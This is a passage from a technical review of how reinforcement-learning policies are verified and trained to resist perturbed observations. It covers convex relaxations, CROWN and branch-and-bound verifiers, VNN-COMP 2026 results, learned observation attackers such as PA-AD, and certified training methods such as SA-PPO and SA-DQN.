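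Splitting the range at $x=0$ removes the problem. For negative $x$ both units are off, and for positive $x$ both equal $x$ and cancel, which leaves 0.25 in either case. The policy is robust, but only the third method proves it. The next table also shows the widest range from $-a$ to $a$ over which each method can certify the action.

| Method | Lower limit on the gap for $a = 1$ | Ranges it can certify |
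|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.75 | $a < 0.25$ |
| Triangle relaxation | −0.25 | $a < 0.5$ |
| One split at $x=0$, then linear bounds | 0.25 | any $a$ |

For the same policy and errors of up to 0.4 around $x=0$, the action certification rate at that observation would be zero under intervals and 100 per cent under the triangle relaxation.

### Straight lines above and below

Solving a linear program with a triangle for each undecided unit is slow in large networks. CROWN, a method that much later work builds on, keeps only one straight line below and one above each unit's graph. Working back from the output, it replaces each unit with its lower line where a smaller value would reduce the gap and with its upper line where a larger value would. After the last replacement, a single linear function of the observation lies below the gap everywhere in the perturbation set:

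$$Q(s',a^*) - Q(s',a) \;\ge\; w \cdot s' + b$$

Minimising a linear function $w \cdot s + b$ needs no search. If each entry of the observation $s$ may be off by up to $\epsilon$, the worst error shifts every entry by $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the function, so the minimum is $w \cdot s + b - \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$.

The result depends on the choice of lines. For an undecided unit, the upper line is the top edge of the triangle, but the lower line can be any line $\alpha z$ with a slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, since all of these stay below the graph. In the two-unit example, a slope of $\alpha$ gives a lower limit of $-0.25 - |\alpha - 0.5|$. The best slope, 0.5, matches the triangle relaxation, while slopes of 0 and 1 do no better than intervals. Fast-Lin, the method of Weng and colleagues, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, which happens to be 0.5 here.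 α-CROWN, a refinement of CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent until the limit stops improving.

The lines make the calculation much faster. In larger networks, Weng and colleagues' certified radii were usually within about 10 per cent of those from linear programming, and computing them was 33 to 14,000 times faster. Their method could handle networks with more than 10,000 units in tens of seconds on one processor core. Everett and colleagues built their run-time defence on Fast-Lin because exact methods were too slow for many robots. Speed matters even more when training on such bounds, because the calculation is repeated for every batch of data.

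### Splitting where it helps

Branch and bound combines quickly computed bounds with the case analysis that an exact answer needs. The verifier first computes a lower bound on the gap over the whole perturbation set. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete. If an attack finds an observation with a negative gap, the property is false. Otherwise the verifier splits the problem into two cases, one with an undecided unit on and one with it off, and computes a new bound for each. It drops every case whose bound is positive and keeps splitting the rest. In the worst case there are still exponentially many cases, but a good bound can eliminate many of them at once.

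The best-known verifier of this kind is α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 round of an annual contest (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). It computes linear bounds on graphics processors. The "β" refers to a technique that includes the condition behind each split in the bounds. Without it, splitting can make the bounds worse. In the two-unit example, assuming that $h_1$ is on gives $h_1 = x$, which requires $x \ge 0$. A calculation that ignored this requirement would consider $x=-1$ and return −0.75, which is worse than the limit before the split.

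A verifier can also divide the range of an input, as in the split at $x=0$. This suits control policies that take only a few measurements as input. Even intervals then give a proof in the two-unit example, because cutting the positive half of the range into eight equal pieces raises the limit to 0.125. Cutting each of five inputs into eight pieces makes 32,768 boxes, which is manageable, but the same approach is impractical for the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs for smaller problems and ReLUs for larger networks.

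### Treating units one at a time

Since the triangle is the smallest convex region around a ReLU's graph, no convex relaxation that handles each unit separately can be tighter, unless it starts from tighter limits on $z$. In the two-unit example, no such method can prove a bound tighter than −0.25. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) takes its name from this limit. According to Everett and colleagues, the paper also showed that several methods with quite different derivations give very similar or identical bounds. Better engineering can therefore make a single-unit relaxation faster, but can tighten it only up to a point.

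Splitting avoids the barrier, and so does relaxing several units together. For the two units in the example, the smallest convex region around all possible triples $(x, h_1, h_2)$ contains only points with $h_1 = h_2$. Minimising over this region gives exactly 0.25 without any splitting.

However, such joint relaxations take a lot of computation. A group of $k$ units can have up to $2^k$ on-off combinations, and 10,000 units form almost 50 million pairs, so a verifier can handle only a small selection of groups. In addition to its splits, α,β-CROWN uses cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that tighten the relaxation.

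Even a joint relaxation of every unit in a layer can fail if the network has two hidden layers and the verifier relaxes them one after the other. Let the first layer compute $h_1 = \max(0,x)$ and $h_2 = \max(0,-x)$, let the second compute $g = \max(0, h_1 - h_2)$, and let the gap be $0.25 - h_1 + g$. Since $h_1 - h_2 = x$, $g$ always equals $h_1$ and the gap is again 0.25. The true values of $(h_1,h_2)$ are $(1,0)$ at $x=1$ and $(0,1)$ at $x=-1$. A convex region that contains both must also contain their midpoint, $(0.5, 0.5)$ at $x=0$, where both units are really 0. At that false point, $g$ is 0 and the gap is −0.25. Splitting at $x=0$ solves this case too, which helps explain why the strongest verifiers still rely on branch and bound.

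### What verifiers could decide by 2026

The 2026 competition had 13 verifiers and 24 benchmarks in its main track, up from 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The main track posed 3,373 questions about 467 networks, with an average time limit between 20 seconds and 20 minutes, depending on the benchmark. α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of them, or about 94 per cent. It proved 1,982 properties and found violations of 1,182. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks of very different kinds:

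| Benchmark | Task of the network | Inputs | Parameters | Average time limit | Questions α,β-CROWN decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Collision advice for aircraft | 5 | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| cersyve | Safety certificates for control tasks | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | about 90 s | 12 of 12 |
| Collins RUL | Remaining life of aircraft parts | 400–800 | 60,000–262,000 | about 350 s | 62 of 62 |
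| cGAN | Generating road images and estimating distance from them | 5 | 500,000–68 million | about 1,030 s | 20 of 21 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifying small photographs | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 |

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to check. The largest image generators have far more parameters than the photograph classifiers, but only five numbers can vary in their input. The CIFAR-100 result understates what verifiers can do with such classifiers, because the team that proposed the benchmark removed the photographs that plain CROWN could certify.

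Some image networks remain hard to check even though their developers trained them to be easy to certify. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six such networks and gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness questions. It timed out on 5 per cent of them overall, and on 14 per cent for the worst network. He then chose 60 of the questions for a benchmark, deliberately including a high share of hard ones, and α,β-CROWN resolved 38 of them.

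Progress on the collision-avoidance policy is easier to measure, because the ten properties and 45 networks date from 2017. Three verifiers now decide all 186 questions within two minutes each, including those on which Reluplex ran out of time. Faster hardware accounts for part of this, but splitting still matters. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs an attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting, proved only 54 of the 139 cases in which the property holds, even though the policy is small and has just five inputs.

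The other control benchmarks require proof of more than an unchanged action. In cersyve, a second network marks states as safe, and the verifier must prove, for every state in a bounded region, that the marked states meet the safety constraints and that the system never leaves the marked set. The benchmark combines this network, the policy and the equations of motion into one network that an ordinary verifier can handle. Three verifiers decided all 12 cases, with the property holding in six and failing in six. SuperSimple found the six violations but proved none of the six true properties. A similar benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, tests whether a controller stabilises a quadrotor drone, and uses a small ReLU network to approximate the drone's equations of motion.

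These results are encouraging for policies that read a handful of measurements. They are less informative about the policies in most reinforcement-learning research, since the listed applications don't include Atari players or simulated walking robots. Reporting an action certification rate also takes many proofs, and at up to 116 seconds per decision, an episode of 1,000 steps could take 32 hours.

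Two policies that behave identically can also differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. Relusplitter, another benchmark in the competition, rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function with more undecided units, which makes its properties harder to prove. A proof can therefore fail because of how the weights represent a policy, even when the policy has the property being checked.

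A verdict that a property fails is also easier to check than a verdict that it holds. A verifier that reports a violation must supply an input that shows it, and the organisers run that input through the network. A verdict that a property holds comes with no such evidence, so it can be trusted only if the software is correct. To catch bugs, the organisers include 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with known answers. Across the main track, they counted 94 wrong or unsupported results from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. They counted none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University produced in two months with the programming assistant Claude Code. The organisers hope eventually to require every verifier to output a proof that separate software can check.

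## Attack experiments on robustly trained policies

Researchers who train robust policies for simulated robots usually evaluate them by attacking the finished policy and reporting the return that remains, rather than by trying to prove anything about a whole episode. This measures how the attack affects return, which a proof about single actions does not, and it works even when the network or the environment is too complicated to verify. But a return under attack is only an upper bound on the worst-case return, and better attacks have repeatedly lowered it.

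### Searching for the worst observation

An attack usually builds a false observation in small steps, starting from the true one. Each step moves in the direction that increases some measure of harm fastest. If a step leaves the perturbation set, the attack moves back into it. The policy receives the result after about ten steps. The search follows only one path through the perturbation set, so a failed attack doesn't rule out a harmful observation elsewhere in the set.

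An attack's measure of harm can also be wrong. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues used five attacks on robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. One adds random noise. The critic attack relies on the value estimates the agent learned during training. The maximal action difference attack moves the action as far as possible from its normal value, whether or not this does harm. The robust Sarsa attack collects episodes from the finished policy, trains a new Q-network on them, and looks for the observation that triggers the action with the lowest value. The fifth combines the previous two.

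The critic attack works poorly against some agents, such as those trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. PPO learns the values of states but not of actions, so the attack shows the agent a state with a low value. The action the agent then chooses may do no harm in the true state. One robustly trained policy for Hopper, the one-legged robot, averaged 3,523 without an attack, 3,666 under the critic attack and 1,403 under the robust Sarsa attack.

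Small details of an attack also affect its strength. Robust Sarsa trains its Q-network with an extra term that keeps the values from jumping when the action changes slightly. Without this term, the same Hopper policy still averaged 3,643 under attack. On Humanoid, a simulated human body, the attack was stronger without the term. It lowered an ordinary policy's return to 716, below the 884 that Zhang and colleagues give as its worst result in their main comparison.

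### Turning the value-loss bound into a penalty

The robust Hopper policy came from SA-PPO, a version of PPO that penalises the policy for reacting to small changes in the observation. The penalty follows from a bound on how much an adversary can reduce the policy's value. This bound grows with the total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities on true and false observations. That distance is hard to compute for most distributions, but it never exceeds $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ.

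For a robot, a PPO policy computes an average action $\mu(s)$ and adds Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma$. If $\Sigma$ is the same for every observation, the divergence depends only on how far the average action moves, and the penalty becomes

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{s} \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \bigl(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\bigr)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \bigl(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\bigr)$$

With a single action and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, an error that shifts the average action by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the penalty. SA-PPO multiplies the penalty by a weight $\kappa$ and adds the result to the ordinary training loss. Zhang and colleagues tried six weights between 0.003 and 1.

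Training with the penalty does not give a policy the theorem's guarantee. The theorem uses the largest distance over all states, whereas the penalty sums the distances only at states the agent visited. Even after training with the penalty, the computed upper limit on the divergence for a Hopper policy was 0.123. This allows a total variation distance of about 0.25, roughly 50 times the level at which the theorem becomes informative. The theorem gives a reason to expect the penalty to help, but no useful lower bound on the trained policy's return.

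SA-DDPG applies the same idea to deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm whose policies add no noise to their actions. The total variation distance for such policies is always 0 or 1, so Zhang and colleagues analyse a version with Gaussian noise added. For small changes, the distance is then proportional to how far the action moves, so SA-DDPG penalises that movement directly.

Both methods need the maximum of the penalty over $B(s)$ for every state in a batch. Gradient ascent that starts at the true observation stays there, because the penalty is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds random noise to each step so that the search can move away. It evaluates the penalty at an actual observation in the set, so its estimate cannot exceed the true maximum but may fall below it. Convex relaxation gives an upper bound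 on the maximum, so if training makes the bound small, the true maximum must also be small.

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) reports a bug in the original SGLD code. The bug makes the noise too weak early in training, when the perturbation set is still small, so the search barely leaves its starting point. Most later research code inherited the bug. In the paper's training runs, SGLD's estimates were far below the upper bounds from convex relaxation, and another search method found larger values in one step than SGLD found in ten.

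### The 2020 results

Zhang and colleagues compared the penalty with naive adversarial training, which runs the critic attack during half or all of the training steps and trains the policy with PPO on the resulting episodes. They tested each policy for 50 episodes without an attack and 50 under each of the five attacks. The table shows their average return without an attack, followed by the lowest of their five averages under attack.

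| Training method | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker2d, ε = 0.05 | Humanoid, ε = 0.075 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,168 → 733 | 4,620 → 914 | 5,271 → 884 |
| Critic attack in half of the steps | 174 → 42 | −11 → −12 | 234 → 98 |
| Critic attack in every step | 6 → 4 | −113 → −115 | 141 → 113 |
| SA-PPO with SGLD | 3,523 → 1,403 | 4,912 → 2,468 | 6,624 → 6,074 |
| SA-PPO with convex relaxation | 3,704 → 1,224 | 4,487 → 2,076 | 6,401 → 4,690 |

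The penalty helped on all three robots, and most on Humanoid, where the SGLD version lost only 8 per cent of its return. On Hopper, the same method still lost 60 per cent. The convex relaxation version did worse under attack on every robot, even though its training controlled an upper limit on the penalty. Its policies may really be weaker, or the attacks may have been less successful against the SGLD policies.

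Naive adversarial training made the agents perform very poorly even without an attack, but it does not always do so. In a later experiment by some of the same researchers, a Hopper policy trained against a critic attack averaged 2,755 without an attack. However, its worst result was 291, compared with 636 for ordinary PPO, so the training still made the policy less robust. With DDPG, attacking half of the training steps also lowered Hopper's worst result, from 606 to 41.

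The penalty also raised Humanoid's return without an attack, from 5,271 to 6,624. This is unlikely to be the result of a lucky training run, because Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 agents with each method and the penalised ones consistently did better. They had also retuned ordinary PPO, which reached only about 2,000 with previously published settings. SA-DDPG brought similar gains over ordinary DDPG, from 1,870 to 4,540 on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, and from 1,487 to 2,254 on the four-legged Ant. Ordinary DDPG did poorly on Walker2d compared with PPO, which reached 4,620, so the penalty may have helped mainly by stabilising an unreliable algorithm. The penalty did not always help, though, and in 2021 SA-PPO averaged 3,632 on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, while ordinary PPO averaged 7,117.

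Running the same training method twice can produce very different policies, because the initial weights and the agent's exploration are random. For SA-DDPG, Zhang and colleagues trained 11 agents in each setting, attacked all of them and reported the one with the median result. This is a fair way to compare training methods, because it avoids presenting a lucky agent as typical. But half of the agents do no better than the median, and a developer who deploys one network still needs to find out how robust that network is.

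### Attackers that learn

The 2020 attacks choose each false observation without planning ahead, whereas the strongest adversary would plan. Against a fixed memoryless policy, that adversary's task is an ordinary Markov decision process with the agent's rewards negated. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, therefore trained the attacker by reinforcement learning. A second neural network receives the true state and outputs an error, which the researchers clip to the perturbation set. Training the attacker requires running the agent many times, but not access to its weights.

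This made attacks on the same agents much stronger. The next table compares the learned attacker with the best of five other attacks, again over 50 episodes and with the same perturbation size for each agent.

| Agent | ε | No attack | Best of five other attacks | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 0.075 | 3,167 | 794 | 636 |
| Hopper, SA-PPO | 0.075 | 3,705 | 1,130 | 1,076 |
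| Walker2d, PPO | 0.05 | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Walker2d, SA-PPO | 0.05 | 4,487 | 3,668 | 2,908 |
| Ant, PPO | 0.15 | 5,687 | 268 | −872 |
| Ant, SA-PPO | 0.15 | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 0.15 | 7,117 | 489 | −660 |
| HalfCheetah, SA-PPO | 0.15 | 3,632 | 3,283 | 3,028 |

The returns were negative because the learned attacker made the ordinary Ant and HalfCheetah policies run backwards, whereas the older attacks made them stop moving. The SA-PPO policies also lost return, but none collapsed.

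Some of these agents seem to be the ones from 2020, because their returns without an attack are almost identical. At the same $\epsilon$, the lowest reported return fell from 733 to 636 and from 1,224 to 1,076 for the two Hopper policies, but rose from 2,076 to 2,908 for an SA-PPO policy on Walker2d. Both papers report the Walker2d policy's return without an attack as 4,487, with a standard deviation of 61. If it is the same network, the 2021 attacks missed a weakness that the 2020 attacks had found, even though the 2021 attacks included hundreds of separately trained attackers. In that case, 2,076 is the better estimate of the policy's worst case.

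Zhang and colleagues call their attacker "optimal" in quotation marks because a trained network only approximates the best attacker. The approximation can be very poor when the observation is an image, since the attacker must choose a change for every pixel. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2021) introduces PA-AD, which splits the task in two. A network called the director learns which way to push the agent's choice of action, and a gradient search called the actor then finds a false image that pushes it as far as possible in that direction. The director has far less to learn, because a game has thousands of pixels but only a few actions. PA-AD needs access to the agent's weights.

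A theorem in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* shows that the best possible director, combined with an actor that solves its search exactly, produces the worst adversary. PA-AD only approximates this pair, but it did far better than earlier attacks against ordinary deep Q-networks on Atari games. An agent that won Pong 21–0 without an attack scored 20 against the 2021 learned attacker, −14 against the best older attack and −21, the lowest possible score, against PA-AD. In RoadRunner, the agent scored 46,278 without an attack, 43,615 against the 2021 attacker, 5,765 against the best older attack and 0 against PA-AD. Each score is an average over 1,000 episodes, with one perturbation size per game. The 2021 attacker would also find the worst adversary if its training succeeded completely, but in Pong it did little more damage than random noise.

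### Training against a learned attacker

A smoothness penalty cannot repair a policy that is fragile for reasons unrelated to its neural network. Zhang and colleagues showed this in 2021 in a small grid world, using an agent that looks up its actions in a table. The agent reaches its goal when it sees its true position, but an adversary who shifts the observed position by one square can repeatedly steer it into a trap. A policy with memory, computed by a planning program, almost eliminated the damage.

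To address this weakness, they developed alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). The attacker trains for a while against the current agent, then the agent trains against the current attacker, and the cycle repeats. In some versions the agent uses a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries forward information from earlier observations.

On Ant, ATLA without memory gave a worst result of only 33. Adding the LSTM raised it to 716, and adding a smoothness penalty too raised it to 3,765, compared with 2,511 for SA-PPO. On HalfCheetah, the full combination reached 4,806 under attack, compared with 3,028 for SA-PPO, and it also did much better than SA-PPO without an attack. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents in each setting and reported the median. These results suggest that both sources of fragility matter, but they are harder to interpret because the worst adversary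 against a policy with memory may need access to the contents of that memory. Tests with an attacker that sees only the current state may therefore understate the danger.

Training a second agent also takes time. In a 2022 paper, *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues proposed an alternative, worst-case-aware training, which estimates the worst-case return without training an attacker. As Andam and colleagues describe the method, convex relaxation first gives a set $\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)$ that covers the actions an adversary could trigger in state $s$. An additional Q-network $\underline{Q}$ then learns from targets that assume the most harmful of these actions at the next step:

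$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \min_{\hat a \in \mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{adv}}(s_{t+1})} \underline{Q}(s_{t+1}, \hat a)$$

The policy learns to prefer actions with high worst-case values, and a smoothness penalty is weighted more heavily in states where a wrong action would be especially harmful. This takes the future into account, which the original penalty does not. But $\underline{Q}$ is a network fitted to sampled episodes, so its estimate can be too high and is not a certified lower bound.

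### A retest with thousands of attackers

Andam and colleagues propose another way to estimate the worst-case return, called Advis, short for adversarial importance sampling. It reuses the episodes that PPO has already collected. For each recorded action $a_k$, it uses convex relaxation to approximate the probability $\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}(a_k \mid s_k)$ that the policy would still choose the action under attack. The method assumes that the adversary makes good actions as unlikely as possible and bad ones as likely as possible. It then weights each episode's return by

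$$\rho = \prod_{k} \frac{\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_k \mid s_k)}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that collected the data. Episodes full of actions that an adversary would encourage therefore count for more. Training can maximise the weighted average return or penalise its shortfall from the ordinary return.

The product is unstable over long episodes. If the adversary makes each of 100 actions 10 per cent less likely, the product falls to about 0.00003. Advis therefore works on short stretches of an episode and increases $\epsilon$ gradually. It needs no second network or extra episodes. In a comparison with similar batch sizes, it took about 1.4 times as long to train as ordinary PPO, while training against PA-AD took almost four times as long as ordinary PPO. Advis uses computed bounds on single actions, but it estimates the return from samples, so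 the estimate is not a certified bound.

To compare training methods, Andam and colleagues trained new agents and tested each one against 2,328 learned attackers. The attackers came from robust Sarsa, the 2021 learned attacker and PA-AD, each run with many settings. The agents have no memory, and none of the other methods gets an extra smoothness penalty unless it already includes one. Radial, one of the methods, trains on a computed upper bound on PPO's loss under attack. The table again gives the return without an attack, followed by the lowest return under attack.

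| Training method | HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker2d, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| Radial | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| Training against the 2021 attacker | 5,401 → 343 | 3,261 → 869 | 6,132 → 222 |
| Training against PA-AD | 4,294 → 1,934 | 3,106 → 615 | 5,781 → 1,624 |
| Worst-case-aware training | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
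| Advis | 4,781 → 4,111 | 2,600 → 1,569 | 4,627 → 2,155 |

Several of these figures are far below earlier ones. The smoothness penalty's worst result on Walker2d was 2,908 in 2021 and 401 here. Stronger attacks may explain part of the difference, but the agents are new and run on a newer version of the simulator, so the figures do not measure a drop in the same agent's worst result. Andam and colleagues left out Adversarial Counterfactual Error, a 2025 method, because it had not converged after two million training steps.

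No single attack was strongest in every case. Robust Sarsa, the oldest of the three, produced the lowest return in 10 of the 18 cases, the 2021 attacker in seven, and PA-AD in one. The Walker2d policy trained against PA-AD averaged a return of 3,737 under the strongest PA-AD attacker but only 1,624 under robust Sarsa. The settings that made PA-AD strong against one training method also tended to differ from those that worked against another, so a researcher who reuses a fixed set of attackers may overestimate how robust a new method is. Earlier papers typically used between 30 and 200 attackers. If only 1 per cent of attackers exploit a policy's weakness, 30 chosen at random will all miss it about three times in four.

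Advis's lowest return under attack was higher than the other methods' on all three robots, though it beat Radial by only 83 points on HalfCheetah. But on Hopper, it had the lowest return of any method when there was no attack. On Walker2d, it beat the smoothness penalty only against the strongest attackers. When Andam and colleagues averaged over more than about the worst 2 per cent of attackers, the penalty did better.

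Even these worst results may be too favourable. Andam and colleagues chose each method's training settings partly by testing candidates against the full set of attackers, then reported returns against the same attackers. A new attacker might find weaknesses that this selection missed. The returns they reported for each attacker are interquartile means, which leave out the lowest and highest quarters of the 1,000 episodes. A policy that falls over immediately in 200 of them can therefore get nearly the same score as one that never falls.

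## Training experiments that minimise a computed bound

Zhang and colleagues used convex relaxation to compute the smoothness penalty for their simulated robots. They borrowed this approach from certified training, in which developers train a network to minimise a computed upper bound on its worst-case loss. If the bounds on the finished network are tight enough, developers can also use them to prove that allowed perturbations cannot change its decisions.

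### Training on the worst case

Certified training comes from image classification, where each image has a known correct label. For every training image, a convex relaxation gives a lower limit on the score of the correct label and an upper limit on the score of every other label, over the whole perturbation set. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, describe the usual loss, which treats these limits as if they were the network's actual scores:

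$$\hat z_y = l_y, \qquad \hat z_{k} = u_{k} \ \text{ for } k \ne y, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{\hat z_y}}{\sum_k e^{\hat z_k}}$$

Suppose an image network gives the correct label a score of 2 and the only other label a score of 1, and perturbing the image can move each score by up to 0.3. The ordinary loss is 0.31. The worst-case loss is 0.51, calculated from scores of 1.7 and 1.3. No allowed perturbation can cause a higher loss, but the actual maximum may be lower, because a perturbation that lowers the first score to 1.7 may not also raise the second to 1.3.

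The bounds are computed by adding, multiplying and comparing the network's weights, so they have gradients, and training can lower the worst-case loss by gradient descent just as it lowers the ordinary loss. Developers usually start with $\epsilon = 0$ and raise it slowly, because if $\epsilon$ starts at its full value, the bounds on an untrained network can be so wide that the easiest way to lower the loss is to make the network ignore its input.

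Training of this kind changes how the network computes its answers. In the small policy described earlier, the gap between two actions' Q-values was $0.25 + h_1 - h_2$, and the two hidden units were always equal. Intervals failed to certify it because they did not account for the cancellation. If the gap is instead $0.25 + wh_1 - wh_2$, it is still always 0.25, but the interval method's lower limit is $0.25 - w$. Training on that limit pushes $w$ towards zero. The policy behaves as before, and intervals can certify it once $w$ is below 0.25.

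Some useful functions need such cancellation, however. The expression $\max(0,x) - 2\max(0,x-0.5)$ rises from 0 to 0.5 and falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. Interval bounds on it run from −1 to 1, four times as wide as the true range. Training on intervals therefore discourages the network from learning this shape, even where it needs the shape to classify images correctly. This is one reason certified training tends to reduce ordinary accuracy. The drop in accuracy is not inevitable in principle, since Jovanović and colleagues cite a proof that networks certifiable with intervals can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired.

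Zhang and colleagues' robot policies show that training on relaxed penalties can make a network much easier to verify. They certified the penalised policies with plain intervals and the ordinary ones with CROWN, a much tighter method. Despite the looser method, the upper limit on how far perturbations could move Walker2d's action was 0.169 for the penalised policy, compared with 2.484 for the ordinary one. For the inverted pendulum, the limit fell only from 0.992 to 0.787, but the penalised policy kept its full return of 1,000 under all five attacks.

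### Tighter bounds, worse networks

A tighter relaxation certifies more of an already trained network, and Jovanović and colleagues tested whether it is also better for training. They trained the same network with each of five relaxations to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of images. In the table below, tightness is a score for how much each relaxation could certify on one ordinarily trained network, and higher is tighter. The last column gives the share of test images certified after training, with $\epsilon = 0.3$ on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

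| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Images certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The loosest method produced the network with the most certified images. Jovanović and colleagues prove that this could not happen with a perfect training algorithm. A strictly tighter relaxation certifies every image that a looser one does, so the best network for the tighter relaxation has at least as high a certified share. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP but did worse, so gradient descent must have failed to find the better weights.

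They attribute the failure to two properties of the relaxations. One is discontinuity, which affects hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP (R). For an undecided unit with input $z$ between $l$ and $u$, the version of CROWN they study uses 0 as the lower line if $-l \ge u$, and $z$ otherwise. When $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, the lowest output the line allows is 0. If a tiny change in a weight raises $u$ to 1.001, the line switches and the lowest allowed output drops to −1, a change that the gradient just before the switch does not reflect.

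Fast-Lin has no such jumps, but it has the other harmful property, which Jovanović and colleagues call sensitivity. Its loss curves sharply under small changes in the weights, so a gradient step may not lower it. The two properties fit the results across several datasets and network designs. They were hard to test separately because changes that improved one property of a relaxation often worsened another.

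Later research has mostly worked around the problem. According to *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024), IBP still beat tighter relaxations on both ordinary and certified accuracy, and the leading methods went further by making IBP's intervals artificially narrow during training. The narrower intervals constrain the network less, but they may no longer contain every output that a perturbation can cause. The training loss is then no longer a guaranteed bound, so a separate, sound verifier has to certify the trained network. That can be slow, and in 2026 even α,β-CROWN timed out on some verification problems for image networks trained this way.

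Network size is less of an obstacle for reinforcement learning because policies are usually small. The robot policies trained with SA-PPO have two hidden layers of 64 units, while researchers have used the same type of relaxation to train large vision models on reduced-size ImageNet photographs. The Atari experiments also involve much smaller perturbations than MNIST experiments. They usually certify actions against changes of one brightness level out of 255, compared with about 76 levels for an $\epsilon$ of 0.3 on MNIST.

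### SA-DQN on four Atari games

SA-DQN, the version of the penalty that Zhang and colleagues designed for deep Q-networks, allows a direct comparison between training on an attack and training on a bound. At each state $s$, let $a^*$ be the action that the network currently prefers. The penalty is

$$\mathcal{R}(s) = \max\Bigl\{\, \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \max_{a \ne a^*} \bigl[\,Q(\hat s, a) - Q(\hat s, a^*)\,\bigr],\; -c \,\Bigr\}$$

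The inner expression measures how close any other action can come to overtaking $a^*$ under an allowed perturbation, or how far ahead of $a^*$ it can get. The penalty stops falling once $a^*$ leads by a small margin $c$ under every allowed perturbation. Training adds a small multiple of the penalty to the ordinary Q-learning loss.

One version estimates the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual step-by-step attack, which can underestimate it. The other computes an upper bound with a relaxation somewhat tighter than plain intervals. Zhang and colleagues avoided plain intervals because other researchers had reported unstable training with them. Both versions train for 6 million frames. The penalty is off for the first 1.5 million frames, then $\epsilon$ rises to 1/255 over the next 4 million and stays there for the last half million.

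A ten-step PGD attack cut the average score of networks trained without the penalty from 21 to −21 in Pong, from 34 to 0 in Freeway and from 1,308 to 56 in BankHeist. The next table gives the two penalised versions' average scores over 50 episodes, without and then with the same attack, followed by their action certification rates on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Game | Penalty from attack | Certified | Penalty from relaxation | Certified |
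|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 → 21 | 0 | 21 → 21 | 1.000 |
| Freeway | 33.9 → 23.7 | 0 | 30.0 → 30.0 | 1.000 |
| BankHeist | 1,245 → 1,006 | 0 | 1,235 → 1,232 | 0.984 |
| RoadRunner | 34,032 → 20,402 | 0 | 44,638 → 44,732 | 0.475 |

In Pong, both versions kept a perfect score under attack, but only the relaxed penalty produced a network whose actions the researchers could certify. In the other three games, the relaxed version held up better under attack, and extending the attack to 50 steps made little difference. But for SA-PPO's walking robots, the version trained on a search kept more of its return. A penalty based on an upper bound therefore makes a policy much easier to certify, but doesn't reliably make it do better under attack.

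The fully certified Freeway policy scored 30 in ordinary play, compared with 34 for the ordinary network. The lower score seems to reflect this training method more than certification itself, since later methods certified more than 99.8 per cent of actions in Freeway while scoring above 33. The relaxed version took about 50 hours to train on one graphics card, compared with 15 for an ordinary network.

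### What a certification rate measures

A rate of 0 means that the verifier could not prove a single action unchanged. An attacker may still be unable to change any of them. Ordinary Pong networks and those trained with the attack penalty both had a rate of 0, but under the same attack the ordinary networks lost every point and the others lost none.

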